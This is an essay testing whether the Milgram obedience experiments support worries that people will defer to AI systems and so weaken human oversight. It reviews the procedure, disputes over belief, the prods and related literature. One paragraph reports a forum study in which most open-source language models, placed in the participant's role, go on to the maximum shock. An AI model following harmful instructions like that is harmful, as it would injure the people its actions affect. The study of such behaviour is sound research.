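# Should AI Safety Arguments Rest on the Milgram Obedience Experiments?

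## The obedience experiments and the argument about AI built on them

The psychologist Stanley Milgram ran his obedience experiments at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. In each session, an experimenter told a member of the public to give another person electric shocks of rising strength. The shocks were fake and the other person was an actor, but nobody told the participant this beforehand. In the version Milgram published first, about two thirds of the participants continued to the strongest shock. Milgram had the Holocaust in mind, and he began his paper by discussing the death camps and pointing out that one person may think up a policy of mass murder but needs many obedient people to carry it out.

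Some writers draw a lesson about artificial intelligence from the same result. If a man in a grey coat can get ordinary people to do what they think is wrong, they reason, then so can an AI system that seems to know more than its users. That would undermine human oversight, a common safeguard in which a person checks what an AI system proposes or does and can overrule it, because an overseer who goes along with everything offers no protection. Whether Milgram's results support this worry depends on what happened in his laboratory and how much of it applies to a person working with an AI system.

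### The baseline procedure

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first condition in detail. Milgram recruited participants through a newspaper advertisement and by post, and told them that the study was about memory and learning. The 40 participants in this condition were men between 20 and 50 from New Haven and nearby towns, including postal clerks, high school teachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers. Milgram paid each man $4.50 and told him that the money was his for turning up, whatever happened afterwards.

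At the laboratory the participant met two other men. A 31-year-old high school biology teacher played the experimenter, with a technician's coat and a stern manner. The other man seemed to be a fellow volunteer but was a mild 47-year-old accountant whom Milgram had trained for the role. The experimenter explained that scientists knew very little about the effect of punishment on learning, and that one volunteer would be the teacher and the other the learner. The two volunteers drew slips of paper from a hat. Both slips had "Teacher" written on them, so the participant always got that job and had reason to think he got it by chance.

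The experimenter then took both men next door, strapped the learner into a chair and fixed an electrode to his wrist, using a paste "to avoid blisters and burns". When the learner asked about the shocks, the experimenter replied that they could be extremely painful but would do no permanent damage. The shock generator in the main room had a row of 30 lever switches, rising from 15 volts on the left to 450 on the right in steps of 15. Labels under the switches ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The participant got a sample shock of 45 volts on his own wrist, which was the only real shock in the experiment.

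The teacher had to read out a list of word pairs, then repeat the first word of a pair with four possible partners. The learner chose one by pressing a button. After every wrong answer, the teacher had to announce a voltage and press the switch for it, moving one switch higher each time. The learner followed a fixed schedule of about three wrong answers to each right one, so the voltage kept rising for as long as the teacher continued.

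What the participant heard through the wall varied between conditions, which popular accounts often mix up. In the first condition there was no voice. The learner pounded on the wall at 300 and 315 volts, and after that he neither knocked nor answered. The experimenter told the participant to count silence as a wrong answer and carry on. The cries that most people associate with the experiment came in a later condition. According to Gibson (2019), in *The Obedience Experiments*, the learner in that condition yelped from 75 volts, demanded to be let out at 150, refused to answer at 300, and was silent from 345. These protests were standard tape recordings, as Russell (2024) explains in *Stanley Milgram’s Obedience Studies*. In Milgram's "New Baseline" condition, the learner also mentioned a mild heart condition at the start and complained about his heart at 150 and 195 volts.

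When a participant said he did not want to go on, the experimenter responded with up to four scripted sentences, which Milgram called prods. He began with "Please continue" or "Please go on". If that failed, he moved on to "The experiment requires that you continue". The third prod was "It is absolutely essential that you continue", and a participant who still objected after that heard the fourth, "You have no other choice, you must go on". Researchers still argue about the effect of this last prod. The experimenter stayed firm without being rude, and returned to the first prod each time the participant made a new objection. If the participant still refused after the fourth prod, the session ended.

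The experimenter also had replies to two particular worries. If a participant asked about lasting injury, the experimenter repeated that there was "no permanent tissue damage". If a participant pointed out that the learner wanted to stop, the experimenter said the participant must go on "whether the learner likes it or not", until the learner knew all the word pairs.

Milgram scored each participant by the highest shock he gave, from 0 to 30. He called participants who broke off before the thirtieth switch "defiant" and those who pressed all thirty "obedient". (In the later version that Gibson describes, the participant had to give the 450-volt shock three times before the experimenter stopped the session.) A condition's full obedience rate is the share of its participants who were obedient.

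In the first condition, 26 of the 40 men (65 percent) obeyed to the end. Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Five stopped there, at the first pounding on the wall, four more refused after one further shock, and the other five refused by 375 volts. Before the experiment, Milgram asked 14 Yale psychology students how many people out of 100 would continue to the end, and their highest guess was three.

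Milgram reported that participants sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen of them had fits of nervous laughter, one so violent that the session had to end. Participants later rated how painful the last shocks had been for the learner, giving an average of 13.42 on a scale that went up to 14. The visible strain and the high pain ratings are the main reason readers took the result to show that people had acted against their own conscience, rather than that they saw no harm in what they were doing.

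Milgram's best-known figure is 65 percent, but he ran over 20 other conditions, and the rates of full obedience he published ranged from zero to 92.5 percent.

### Obedience, compliance, deference and reliance

Writers who apply Milgram to AI tend to use four words interchangeably, though they mean different things. Obedience is doing what an authority says because the authority says it, even against one's own values. Compliance is broader and means doing what one is asked or told for any reason. Deference concerns belief and means replacing one's own judgment with another's. Reliance is acting on the output of a person or a system, whether or not that is justified.

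Suppose a junior cook thinks the fish has gone off, but the head chef tells him to serve it. If he still thinks it is bad and serves it because the chef has authority over him, he obeys. If he decides that the chef must know better and the fish is probably fine, he defers. If he serves it because he wants to get home and an argument would take half an hour, he complies without obeying or deferring. If instead he never smelled the fish, because the chef checks every delivery in the morning, he relies on the chef. That reliance may be sensible, since kitchens could hardly run without it.

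Suppose an AI tool marks a scan as clear despite a faint shadow, and a radiologist signs it off. She might see the shadow and still believe in it, but feel that it isn't her place to contradict the tool. That would be obedience, if a tool can be an authority at all. She might look again and conclude that the tool is right, which is deference. She might sign because her hospital requires a form for every disagreement and she has no time to fill one in, which is compliance, though more with the hospital's rule than with the tool. Or she might read only the scans that the tool flags, and so never open this one. In every case, the hospital's records would show that the tool and the doctor both called the scan clear, and if the shadow was a tumour, the patient would be equally badly off. But the cases need very different remedies. A shorter form would help the doctor who is short of time, but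 not the one who now believes that the scan is clear.

The same difficulty affects Milgram's own measure. The last switch a man pressed records how far he complied. Calling this obedience adds a claim about why he complied, which the measure cannot settle. Some of the compliance may have been deference. The experimenter gave orders, but he also told participants that the shocks would do no permanent damage. A participant who believed him and felt easier about continuing was deferring to him as an expert on electricity.

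### The argument in four premises

The argument about AI rarely appears in full. Put together from the places where people make parts of it, it looks like this:

1. Most ordinary people will follow an authority into doing what they think is wrong.
2. The appearance of authority is what moves them: the coat, the institution, the confident manner.
3. AI systems have that appearance, or soon will.
4. Accepting an AI system's output is the same kind of act as following the experimenter's instructions.

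Therefore people will defer to AI systems against their own judgment, and human oversight of AI will fail.

Milgram's data bear directly on only the first half of the argument. His main result is the evidence for premise 1. His variations give some support to premise 2. In one of them, a man who seemed to be another volunteer gave the orders, and only 4 of 20 participants went to the end. That fits the idea that people were responding to the experimenter's standing. It does not show that the outward signs of standing were enough by themselves, because the real experimenter also differed from the volunteer in what he could be expected to know and in being responsible for the study.

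Premises 3 and 4 are about machines, which Milgram never put in the experimenter's place. The argument depends most on premise 4, which gets the least attention. Milgram's participant had to decide what to do, and on the usual reading he already knew the answer. The learner wanted to get out, and the experimenter never denied it but insisted on continuing. Nobody would say the participant ought to have gone along with him. The radiologist, by contrast, faces a question of fact on which the tool may well be right and she may well be wrong. If it has a better record than hers on faint shadows, a careful doctor ought to go along with it, at least until she has a particular reason to think it has made a mistake.

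Still, premise 4 has some basis. Some software does issue instructions, and people sometimes follow them while thinking that they shouldn't. *Computer says no* (Weggemans, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, describes a tourist who cycled into a motorway tunnel in Amsterdam because his navigation app sent him there. He had noticed the red signs and remembered thinking that cyclists were not allowed in, but he went in anyway. The thesis also describes a Belgian woman who set out for Brussels, an hour away, and drove to Zagreb without questioning her satnav. She noticed the road signs changing language, but she seems to have had no contrary judgment to suppress, so her mistake was to rely on the satnav. Both stories turn up in discussions of people who obey machines, but the cyclist's is much closer to obedience and is the only one that resembles Milgram's experiments.

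The second half of the conclusion also doesn't follow from the first. People could often defer to AI without oversight failing, because deferring does no harm when the system is right. Oversight fails if people defer often enough to matter in cases where the system is wrong and they could have noticed. A rate of 65 percent in one laboratory condition is not an estimate of how often that happens. In that condition, 14 of the 40 men refused, and a separate argument about AI starts from people like them, on the ground that human refusal is a safeguard against the abuse of power.

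### Who makes the argument

Few serious AI safety documents depend on Milgram. The rest raise concerns that sound similar but support them with other evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy brief on human oversight from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), starts from automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other available evidence. It works through case studies such as the contrasting cockpit designs of Airbus and Boeing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for human oversight, draws on experiments with doctors who received AI advice on medical images, and on criticism of policies that require people to supervise government algorithms. This evidence is about people using machines, so arguments based on it do not need premise 4.

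The literature on AI persuasion is less relevant to Milgram's experiments than it may seem, because persuasion changes what people believe. *Artificial Influence* (2023) warns that systems more persuasive than 99 percent of humans could degrade public debate and contribute to a loss of human control. But an overseer persuaded by an AI system no longer thinks the system is wrong, whereas Milgram's participants are of interest because they seemed to obey while still thinking the experimenter was wrong. Weggemans makes the same distinction, following the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who defined authority by contrast with both force and argument.

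The most substantial early use of Milgram to make a point about computers is *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), which Cummings wrote while at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She argued that software that helps people make decisions in weapons control and medicine can become a "moral buffer", which lets its users feel that the decision was not really theirs. One of her examples is APACHE, a hospital system for predicting when further treatment would be futile. A doctor using it might come to feel that the computer had decided to turn off life support.

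Cummings does write that users may see the computer as a "legitimate authority", which is almost the wording of premise 3. But she uses Milgram's numbers to make a point about distance. She reports that 70 percent of participants refused when they could see the learner, against 35 percent when he was out of contact, and compares this with firing a missile from a thousand miles away. (This slightly overstates the contrast. By the figures in Gibson's chapter, 60 percent refused when the learner was simply in the same room. The 70 percent comes from a condition in which the participant also had to hold the learner's hand down on a shock plate.) Her evidence that people treat computers as responsible agents comes from other sources, and part of it is weak. In interviews, 29 computer science students held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors, but that is very different from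 doing wrong on a computer's instructions.

Weggemans gives the fullest scholarly version of the argument, in a thesis on "digital authority" that treats Milgram's variations as experiments with cues. Weggemans argues that people learn from childhood what an authority looks like, and that the right cues set off a familiar script of doing as they are told. A machine that gives off similar cues could set off the same script. This covers premises 2 and 3 and much of 4. As an illustration, Weggemans describes how airline staff applied the American terrorist watch list. They kept a pilot off his own plane because his name was on the list, and turned away federal air marshals from flights they were there to protect. Some of the people who enforced such output admitted that they disagreed with it.

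In these cases, it is hard to say whose authority people were obeying. The United States government backed the computer, and an employee who let a listed passenger through would have had to answer for it. Weggemans raises a version of this doubt by asking whether people in such situations recognise the authority of the technology or that of its designers. Weggemans also lists other scholars who have written of "algorithmic", "robotic" or "machine" authority, and remarks that most do so only in passing.

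Thom Hawkins, who works on AI for the US Army, relies even less on the experiments. In the Modern War Institute's *The System and the Singularity*, he warns that people may simply cede control to automation and quotes Milgram's remark that communal living requires some system of authority, but he doesn't use the experiments' results. His explanation of why soldiers would yield to an AI system also counts against premise 2. He writes that the system has "expert power", meaning that it has some knowledge or ability the human lacks. Someone who yields for that reason is deferring to what he takes to be better knowledge, and may be right to do so.

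Essayists have used the comparison more freely. Watters, in *Authoritarianism and the Agentic State (and Andor)*, calls Milgram's work "roundly discredited" but still uses it as a cultural artifact to think with. The comparison appeals partly because of a shared word. Milgram called the condition in which people feel like instruments of someone else's will the "agentic state", and technology companies now sell "agentic AI". Watters asks whether people who use these products control them or submit to them, and leaves the question open. Robbins, in the 2026 essay *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, draws on a new analysis of the session recordings and compares an AI system to the experimenter when he sat quietly and let participants skip steps of the procedure. In the AI case, a tired user stops checking the output, and the system keeps producing polished answers as if nothing had changed.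 This argument doesn't involve obedience, so it differs from the one in four premises and is arguably more plausible.

LessWrong, a forum where much discussion of AI safety takes place, also features a version of Milgram's experiment with the roles reversed. *Open source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks* puts language models in the participant's role, and most of them reach the last shock level or come close. This result bears on whether AI systems will follow bad instructions from people, not on whether people will follow bad advice from AI systems. The two questions are easy to confuse because they are discussed in the same terms.

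The best example of the whole argument in one place comes from a weak source, an unsigned online glossary called the You On AI Field Guide. Its entry *Automation Bias* describes automation bias as the modern successor to the obedience experiments. In this account, contradictory data take the place of the screams, and language models have the features that made the experimenter effective: a well-known institution behind them, a steady manner and an air of confidence. The entry concedes that researchers on automation bias have not generally engaged with Milgram, and that the link is a theoretical observation. But it also contains the sharpest form of the worry about oversight. It says that "Milgram's subjects were in the loop", with their own fingers on the switches, and that their presence protected no one. That comparison has real force if the men at the switches thought they were hurting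 somebody.

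## Did participants believe the shocks were real?

Premise 1 is about people who do what they think is wrong, so a man who pressed the last switch because he was sure the shocks were fake can't support it. Milgram knew that his results depended on participants believing the shocks were real. In the first pilot study, which his students ran in November 1960, 60 percent of participants continued to the end. But the shock generator looked fake and the students were poor actors, and Milgram suspected that some participants had not believed the setup. According to Russell, Milgram then built a machine that could fool electrical engineers and chose his actors carefully.

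Milgram thought these changes had worked. He later reported that 80.1 percent of participants said they had "fully" or "probably" believed the shocks were real. Researchers still disagree about whether to trust that figure and what it means.

### Early doubts about the deception

Orne and Holland (1968) made the first detailed case against Milgram on this point in *On the Ecological Validity of Laboratory Deceptions*. They argued that volunteers for psychology experiments know that psychologists often hide a study's purpose, so they look for clues, and that Milgram's procedure offered many. The experimenter could easily have pressed the switches himself, so there was no obvious need for a teacher unless the teacher was the one under study. The learner screamed when a shock came but otherwise sat quietly and went on answering. The experimenter calmly took notes while a man in the next room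 demanded to be let out of a fairly trivial study of memory.

Milgram treated the experimenter's calm as a sign of authority. Orne and Holland thought participants could just as well take it as a sign that nobody was in danger, since a responsible scientist would not sit there while someone was being hurt. They compared the situation to a magic act in which one volunteer lies in a guillotine and another releases the blade. The second volunteer may laugh nervously, but he does it because he knows the magician would not let anyone die.

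In an earlier experiment by Orne and a colleague, five of six hypnotised participants threw what looked like fuming nitric acid at another person, as did all six participants who were pretending to be hypnotised. Participants also reached into the acid with bare fingers to fetch a penny, and picked up a snake they knew was poisonous. Afterwards they said they had never doubted that the researchers had made the tasks safe. Orne's colleagues, who were not taking part in an experiment, refused to do any of these things.

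Holland had also repeated Milgram's procedure for his doctorate. In pilot sessions, participants told him they were certain that the learner had escaped or that someone had released him, so Holland added moans and groans to the later shocks. Even then, three quarters of participants said under careful questioning that they had not really believed in the set-up.

That result is very far from Milgram's 80.1 percent. Orne and Holland explain the gap by what they call a "pact of ignorance". A participant who has seen through an experiment may realise that admitting it would make his session useless. The experimenter doesn't want to lose the session either, so he asks a quick question and accepts the answer. Milgram's figure could well be too high for this reason. But careful questioning can also mislead, because a man who is repeatedly asked about his suspicions may work out which answer the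 interviewer is hoping for.

One of Orne and Holland's arguments is weaker. Milgram got high obedience even when the learner complained about his heart, and they took this as proof that the deception had failed, since it is hard to imagine anyone continuing in those circumstances. But Milgram was trying to find out whether people would continue.

### Murata's unpublished analysis

For decades, the debate relied on little more than Milgram's summary figure. Then Gina Perry, a science historian, found an unpublished analysis in his archive. Milgram's research assistant, Taketo Murata, had compared what participants said they believed with the highest shock level they reached. Perry, Brannigan, Wanner and Stam reanalysed the data with newer statistical methods in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram’s Obedience Experiments* (2020), which went online in August 2019.

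They found that in 18 of 23 conditions, participants who said they had fully believed in the shocks stopped earlier on average than those who had not fully believed. *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims about obedience* (Dolan, 2019) reports more results from the 656 questionnaires. Fifty-six percent of participants defied the experimenter at some point. Perry told Dolan that people who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter. She concluded that most participants had resisted, and that wanting to spare the learner was a significant reason.

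The pattern across conditions is unlikely to be due to chance. If belief made no difference and each condition were equally likely to go either way, 18 or more of the 23 would point in this direction about once in 190 tries. But the calculation doesn't measure how large the differences were or show that doubt made people continue.

The 56 percent figure is less informative than it sounds. Milgram designed many of his variations to reduce obedience, and in three of them nobody obeyed. As Gibson points out in *The Obedience Experiments*, a majority of defiant participants across all conditions does not undermine the high obedience rates in the standard ones. If Milgram had run more sessions of the standard version and fewer of the others, most participants would have obeyed.

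Pooling the conditions can also distort the link between belief and defiance. Obedience was lower when the learner was in the same room. Seeing him appear to suffer may have given participants less reason to doubt the shocks and also more reason to stop, even if they had never doubted them. If both happened, pooling would make believers look more defiant than they were within any single condition. (Orne and Holland suggested that greater plausibility itself explained the drop in obedience, since good actors are more convincing close up.) The count of 18 out of 23 avoids this problem because it compares people within the same condition.

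Hindsight could still have distorted the participants' answers about belief, because they gave them after learning that the shocks were fake. A man who had gone to 450 volts had a good reason to remember having doubts, because they made what he had done look much better. A man who had refused had no such reason, and might prefer to remember that he had stood up for someone in real pain. If enough people adjusted their memories like this, the obedient would report more doubt than the defiant even if both groups had believed equally at the time.

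### What obedient participants said straight after the session

Answers that participants gave before they learned the truth would be less open to this objection. Hollander and Turowetz (2017), in *Normalizing trust*, studied 91 interviews that Milgram's staff secretly recorded immediately after the sessions, 46 with obedient participants and 45 with defiant ones. The interviewer was the man who had just played the experimenter.

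*New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) lists the reasons obedient participants gave for obeying. The most common, given at least once by 72 percent, was that the learner had not really come to harm. Just under 60 percent said they had been following instructions. Fewer than 25 percent mentioned the importance of the experiment, and about 10 percent mentioned having taken the money and owing their side of the bargain. Many people gave more than one reason.

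The 72 percent figure does not settle the matter against Milgram, because participants who said the learner was not really harmed may still have believed the shocks were real. One man told the experimenter, "If it was that serious you woulda stopped me." He might have thought the whole thing was an act, or he might have thought the shocks hurt a great deal but were not dangerous. The second view was a natural one, since the experimenter had promised that there would be no permanent tissue damage. Another participant said he "just figured that somebody had let him out", which explains why he carried on once the learner went silent, but not why he carried on before then.

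These men also had a reason to justify themselves, because they had just given what looked like very strong shocks and were talking to the person who had told them to. Their excuses in the interviews could not have depended on having learned about the hoax, but anyone could say "I didn't think he was in any real danger" without knowing about it.

In Hachette Learning's *Explaining Milgram*, Hollander and Turowetz propose that participants dealt with a very confusing situation by treating it as normal. The learner was demanding to stop while the experimenter calmly told participants to go on, and they acted as if the learner was not "really" being harmed. People can act on such an assumption without deciding whether it is true, so participants may not have had a fixed belief about the shocks.

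### The case that participants did believe

Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024) give the fullest reply to the sceptics in *True believers*. They argue that the sceptics' view, which they call the "incredulity hypothesis", explains neither how participants behaved nor what they said about the experience. They also make their case to a wider audience in a Scientific American essay, *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. They point out that, in Milgram's own data, participants overwhelmingly said they had believed in the procedure, and that obedient and defiant participants reported very similar levels of belief. They add that many participants were visibly upset, which is hard to understand if they knew the shocks were fake.

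The argument from distress is good, but Holland's experiment complicates it. He added two groups who had reason to be suspicious. He told one that something about the experiment would be "fishy" and that they should act like ordinary participants. He told the other that the shocks were a tenth as strong as labeled. Both groups obeyed about as much as the ordinary participants and looked just as anxious. An experimenter who didn't know which group was which couldn't tell them apart.

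This is weaker evidence against the distress argument than it first appears. Holland had asked the first group to act as if they believed the shocks were real, so they were supposed to look upset. The second group still thought they were giving shocks. A tenth of 450 volts is 45 volts, the same as the sample shock, which Orne and Holland themselves describe as extremely uncomfortable. Neither group shows that people who privately think the shocks are fake will sweat and tremble without being asked to.

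Still, distress doesn't require certainty. Someone who thinks there is a one in four chance that he is badly hurting a stranger has plenty to be upset about. So the visible strain counts against the idea that most participants confidently saw through the deception, but it fits people who were unsure just as well as people who fully believed. (The recordings also show, according to PsyPost's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments* (2026), that obedient participants broke the procedure more often than defiant ones, which is open to the same range of readings.)

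Some participants who said afterwards that they believed the shocks were real might not have meant it literally. *On Milgram Experiments* (2024), a blog post responding to the essay, compares participants to guests at a murder mystery game. A guest might truthfully say that he believed the butler did it, without thinking that anyone had died. Likewise, a participant might say that he believed the learner was getting shocks, and mean only that this was how the experiment was supposed to work. Questionnaire answers can't rule this out, but it seems unlikely that many participants meant it that way, particularly the man who checked the newspaper obituaries afterwards in case he had helped to kill the learner.

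### How both sides can read the same answers

Perry and her colleagues found a clear difference in obedience between believers and doubters, while Doris and colleagues found that obedient and defiant participants believed to a similar degree. Rough arithmetic shows that the same answers can produce both findings.

Of 656 participants, 56 percent is about 367 who defied, which leaves 289 who obeyed. If 80.1 percent fully or probably believed, there were about 525 believers and 131 others. The number of believers who obeyed then depends on how strongly doubt went together with obedience:

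| Assumption | Believers who obeyed | Others who obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who did not believe obeyed | 158 of 525 (30%) | 131 of 131 (100%) |
| Believers were 2.5 times as likely to defy | 191 of 525 (36%) | 98 of 131 (75%) |
| Belief made no difference | 231 of 525 (44%) | 58 of 131 (44%) |

The middle row is an illustration, not a finding, because it applies Perry's ratio to Milgram's own dividing line. In that row, doubters obeyed twice as often as believers, which is Perry's point. (If the ratio refers to odds, meaning the number who defied for each one who obeyed, the gap narrows, with about 40 percent of believers and 62 percent of doubters obeying.) Yet about two thirds of those who obeyed were believers, because there were so many more believers than doubters. Among the defiant, the share was 91 percent, so it would be generous to call the two groups "very similar". But the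 two-thirds share is enough to show that disbelief can't account for all of the obedience, as long as the 80.1 percent figure is roughly right.

It matters a lot where we draw the line between believers and doubters. Murata compared participants who fully believed with everyone else, so someone who had some doubts but thought he was probably hurting the learner was grouped with someone who was certain it was a trick. Milgram grouped people who had some doubts but thought the shocks were probably real with the believers. Milgram's choice seems better for premise 1, since most people think it is wrong to do something that will probably cause a stranger severe pain. Murata's is reasonable for testing whether doubt made it easier to continue, because even a small doubt might help.

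These figures can't show that doubt caused obedience. A man might have continued because he had doubts, talked himself into them because he felt bad about continuing, or made them up afterwards. The same gap would appear in the questionnaires in all three cases, but only in the first would removing the doubt have made him stop.

### What is left of premise 1

In Milgram's first condition, 26 of 40 men obeyed. If four in five of them believed the shocks were real, as in the questionnaires overall, there were 32 believers and 8 others. Even if all 8 others obeyed, 18 of the believers, or 56 percent, must have obeyed too, which barely supports the claim about "most ordinary people". But if three quarters disbelieved, as Holland found in his own version, there were 30 disbelievers, and all 26 obedient men could have been among them. The obedience rate among believers, which is what matters for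 premise 1, therefore depends almost entirely on which measure of belief one trusts, and both measures have obvious faults.

Russell and a colleague, Gregory, try to avoid the problem by arguing that belief was never essential. Because a wall separated the two rooms, no participant could be certain the shocks were fake. Anyone who continued on a hunch was therefore risking another man's safety and should have stopped. A few doubters did stop. In a condition that Milgram never published, participants brought along a friend or relative, who became the learner. One participant said he didn't believe in the shocks, but he answered "I can't take that chance" when the experimenter suggested that in that case he might as well finish.

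This is a fair criticism of the people who continued, but it changes the premise. Premise 1 says that people do what *they* think is wrong. Someone who trusts a university not to let him electrocute a man may be careless, but he may not think he is doing anything wrong. Orne and Holland point out that people routinely place this kind of trust in the mechanics who repair their brakes and the doctors who prescribe them pills.

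Participants who fully believed the shocks were real did not always feel a conflict of conscience. Milgram describes a man he calls Mr Batta, who continued to the end and thanked the experimenter for the honour of taking part. Months later, Mr Batta wrote that he had fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks, and that the experiment had not bothered him at all.

Milgram once suggested avoiding this dispute by paying volunteers a large sum to receive, with their agreement, real shocks of up to 450 volts. He guessed that the results would be much the same. Later researchers have used real but milder shocks, with no cover story. Milgram's own data support a weaker version of premise 1, that some ordinary people, and quite possibly many, will keep hurting a stranger on an authority's instructions while believing the pain is real and hating what they are doing. Others will continue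 because they assume the authority has made the procedure safe.

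## Were participants obeying orders?

Even the weaker version of premise 1 assumes that people act on an authority's instructions. Milgram started from the same assumption, writing in 1963 that someone "who is commanded by a legitimate authority ordinarily obeys". But his experimenter gave few commands in the ordinary sense, and participants nearly always refused the most direct one. Some psychologists have concluded that the experiments were not about obedience.

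### The order that failed

When a participant hesitated, the experimenter used four prods in sequence, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". In *Nothing by mere authority*, Haslam, Reicher and Birney asked 25 people what each prod sounded like. 88 percent chose "request" for the first, and 76 percent chose "order" for the fourth. They disagreed about the middle two, though the largest group took "The experiment requires that you continue" as an appeal to science.

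If participants were following orders, the fourth prod should have been the hardest to resist. The psychologist Jerry Burger found the reverse in a shortened replication published in 2009. Sixty-four percent of participants continued after the first prod, 46 percent after the second, 10 percent after the third, and none after the fourth.

The evidence from Milgram's own recordings is almost as clear. *Obedience without orders* (Gibson, 2019) reports that in two of Milgram's conditions the experimenter used the fourth prod on 23 participants. Two gave further shocks, and one of them went on to 450 volts. Another participant answered the prod, "If this were Russia maybe, but not in America." Robbins writes that no participant continued after hearing the fourth prod, which is true of Burger's replication but not quite of Milgram's experiments.

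Burger himself noticed a weakness in these figures. The prods always came in the same order, so people heard the fourth only after refusing the other three. If 100 people hesitated and then responded at Burger's rates, about 17 would still be refusing when the experimenter told them they had no choice. Those 17 might have stopped no matter what he said next.

Haslam and colleagues tried to separate the wording of Milgram's prods from the order in which they were given, using an online study. Each of 100 volunteers looked at up to 30 photographs of groups of people and chose a negative word to describe each group. Choosing one was easy for the first group, the Ku Klux Klan, but the groups became steadily more pleasant, and the last was a family out for a walk. After every photograph the volunteer saw one of the prods, the same one each time.

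| Prod | Called it an order | Continued after it in Burger's replication | Finished the online task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please continue | 4% | 64% | 24% |
| The experiment requires that you continue | 16% | 46% | 64% |
| It is absolutely essential that you continue | 36% | 10% | 56% |
| You have no other choice, you must go on | 76% | 0% | 44% |

Haslam and colleagues concluded that people "do not naturally obey orders" and persevere for the sake of a cause they identify with. The appeal to science did work best. But the study is poor evidence that orders are ineffective, because more people finished after the order (11 of 25) than after the polite request (6 of 25). People given the order got through slightly fewer photographs on average, but the groups were too small for either difference to mean much. The order, which was the fourth prod, was also probably hard to take seriously, because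 "You have no other choice" appeared above a button marked "Click to Stop".

*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) dismisses the study as unrelated to Milgram's because nobody in it faced a moral dilemma, harmed anyone or came under real pressure from an authority. That is mostly right, but the comparison is still useful. "Please continue" worked very badly on a screen and very well in a laboratory, so the words themselves probably contributed little to its success in the laboratory.

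### When a polite request works as a command

Grzyb and Dolinski argue that a subordinate can hear a polite request from an authority as an implicit command. A police officer who says "please step out of the car" is not offering a choice. They also think the fourth prod failed because the experimenter was breaking a promise. He had assured participants that they could withdraw at any time, and many of them rebelled when he said they had no choice.

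Their first point is convincing. In *Please continue*, Kaposi, a psychologist at the Open University, reports that "Please continue" was by far the most common prod in recordings of 140 of Milgram's sessions, and that participants almost always went on after it. In one session, a woman gave a 405-volt shock and heard nothing from the learner, who had been screaming earlier. She asked whether he was all right. The experimenter said "Please continue", and after a silence she announced 420 volts and pressed the switch. "Please continue" makes no sense as an answer to her question, but it made clear what the experimenter expected her to do.

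The point about the broken promise fits modern replications better than Milgram's own sessions. Grzyb and Dolinski told their participants at least three times, once in writing, that they could leave. The promise Milgram described in 1963 was that participants could keep the money. Still, some of his participants clearly thought they were free to go. When the experimenter told one woman that she had no other choice, she replied that they were there of their own free will and did have a choice. He immediately said that if she wouldn't continue, they would have to stop.

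The fourth prod was therefore a bluff, and nothing happened to participants who refused. A sergeant or a manager can usually impose consequences for a refusal. The prod's failure shows that people resist an order when the person giving it cannot enforce it and has already tried three milder prods, but it is not good evidence about orders in general.

But Grzyb and Dolinski's reply creates a problem. If a request counts as a command whenever it works, and the one real command doesn't count because it broke a promise, then we can no longer tell from the prods whether people were following orders, and we need other evidence.

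Gibson proposes a new definition of obedience that doesn't require orders, "submission to the requirements of an authority". He points out that people obey the law without waiting for a police officer to command them. In his view, the laboratory, the university and the shock machine had usually persuaded participants before the experimenter needed to say anything, and a direct order was a sign that this persuasion had failed. The experiment by Grzyb and Dolinski supports his view. In their standard version, which stopped at 150 volts, the median number of prods was zero, so at least half of the participants needed no urging.

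Gibson's main example is a man in the condition where participants had to hold the learner's hand down on a shock plate. The learner said he was no longer part of the experiment and asked the man not to push his hand down. The man asked the experimenter a question about the procedure, then pushed the hand down. He never objected and continued to the end. The closest he came to reluctance was near the last switch, when he apparently pressed it too lightly and the experimenter told him to make sure he heard the buzz.

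This man was obedient under Gibson's definition. That doesn't make him an example for premise 1, because little in the recording suggests that he thought he was doing wrong. A definition that doesn't require an order also makes it easier to count people who didn't mind giving the shocks as obedient.

### How far the experimenter left the script

Other participants argued a great deal, including some who gave every shock. The man shown longest in Milgram's film of the experiments repeatedly questions and resists the experimenter but still continues to 450 volts. The experimenter argued back and did not always keep to his script.

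Milgram wrote that it was important to standardise what the experimenter said, but Gibson (2013), in *'The last possible resort'*, found numerous departures from the script in the recordings, some of them large. In one session in August 1961, a participant refused to go beyond 120 volts unless the learner agreed. The experimenter, played by John Williams, tried several of his scripted lines without success, then left the room for under a minute, came back and said that the learner "seems willing enough to go on". The participant went back to the word list.

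The tape was still running later that evening when Milgram and Williams discussed this tactic. They agreed that Williams should use it only as "the last possible resort", after the ordinary prods had failed, and only for participants who insisted on a check. He used it twice more that month and followed neither rule. On the second of these occasions, he reported that the learner "doesn't seem particularly eager to continue" but said that they must go on. The participant gave seven more shocks before objecting again.

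Gibson found no mention of the tactic in anything Milgram published. All three participants eventually broke off, so it didn't change the full obedience rate, though it slightly raised the average shock. Williams had dropped it by the following spring. When a woman asked him to find out whether the learner wanted to continue, he told her that he could contact the learner only through the microphone. That reply wasn't in the script either. Even the rule for using the fourth prod is uncertain. In Milgram's 1963 paper it is the last of a series, but in a 1965 paper the experimenter says it whenever someone tries to stop. Perry, who found Murata's analysis of belief, has also criticised Milgram for such departures from the script.

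The experimenter's false assurances matter most for whether we call the behaviour obedience. One participant stopped at 120 volts, worried that the learner didn't want to go on. Williams, the experimenter, falsely told him that the learner did, and he resumed. He was deferring to the experimenter on a question of fact, and he may have had no objection left for an order to overcome.

It is harder to tell how much the arguing contributed to the results. Kaposi found that Williams's arguments were "spectacularly unsuccessful" and tended to come just before the participant quit. But as with the fourth prod, Williams had no reason to argue with people who were already continuing. His arguments may have been useless, or he may have saved them for people who had more or less decided to leave.

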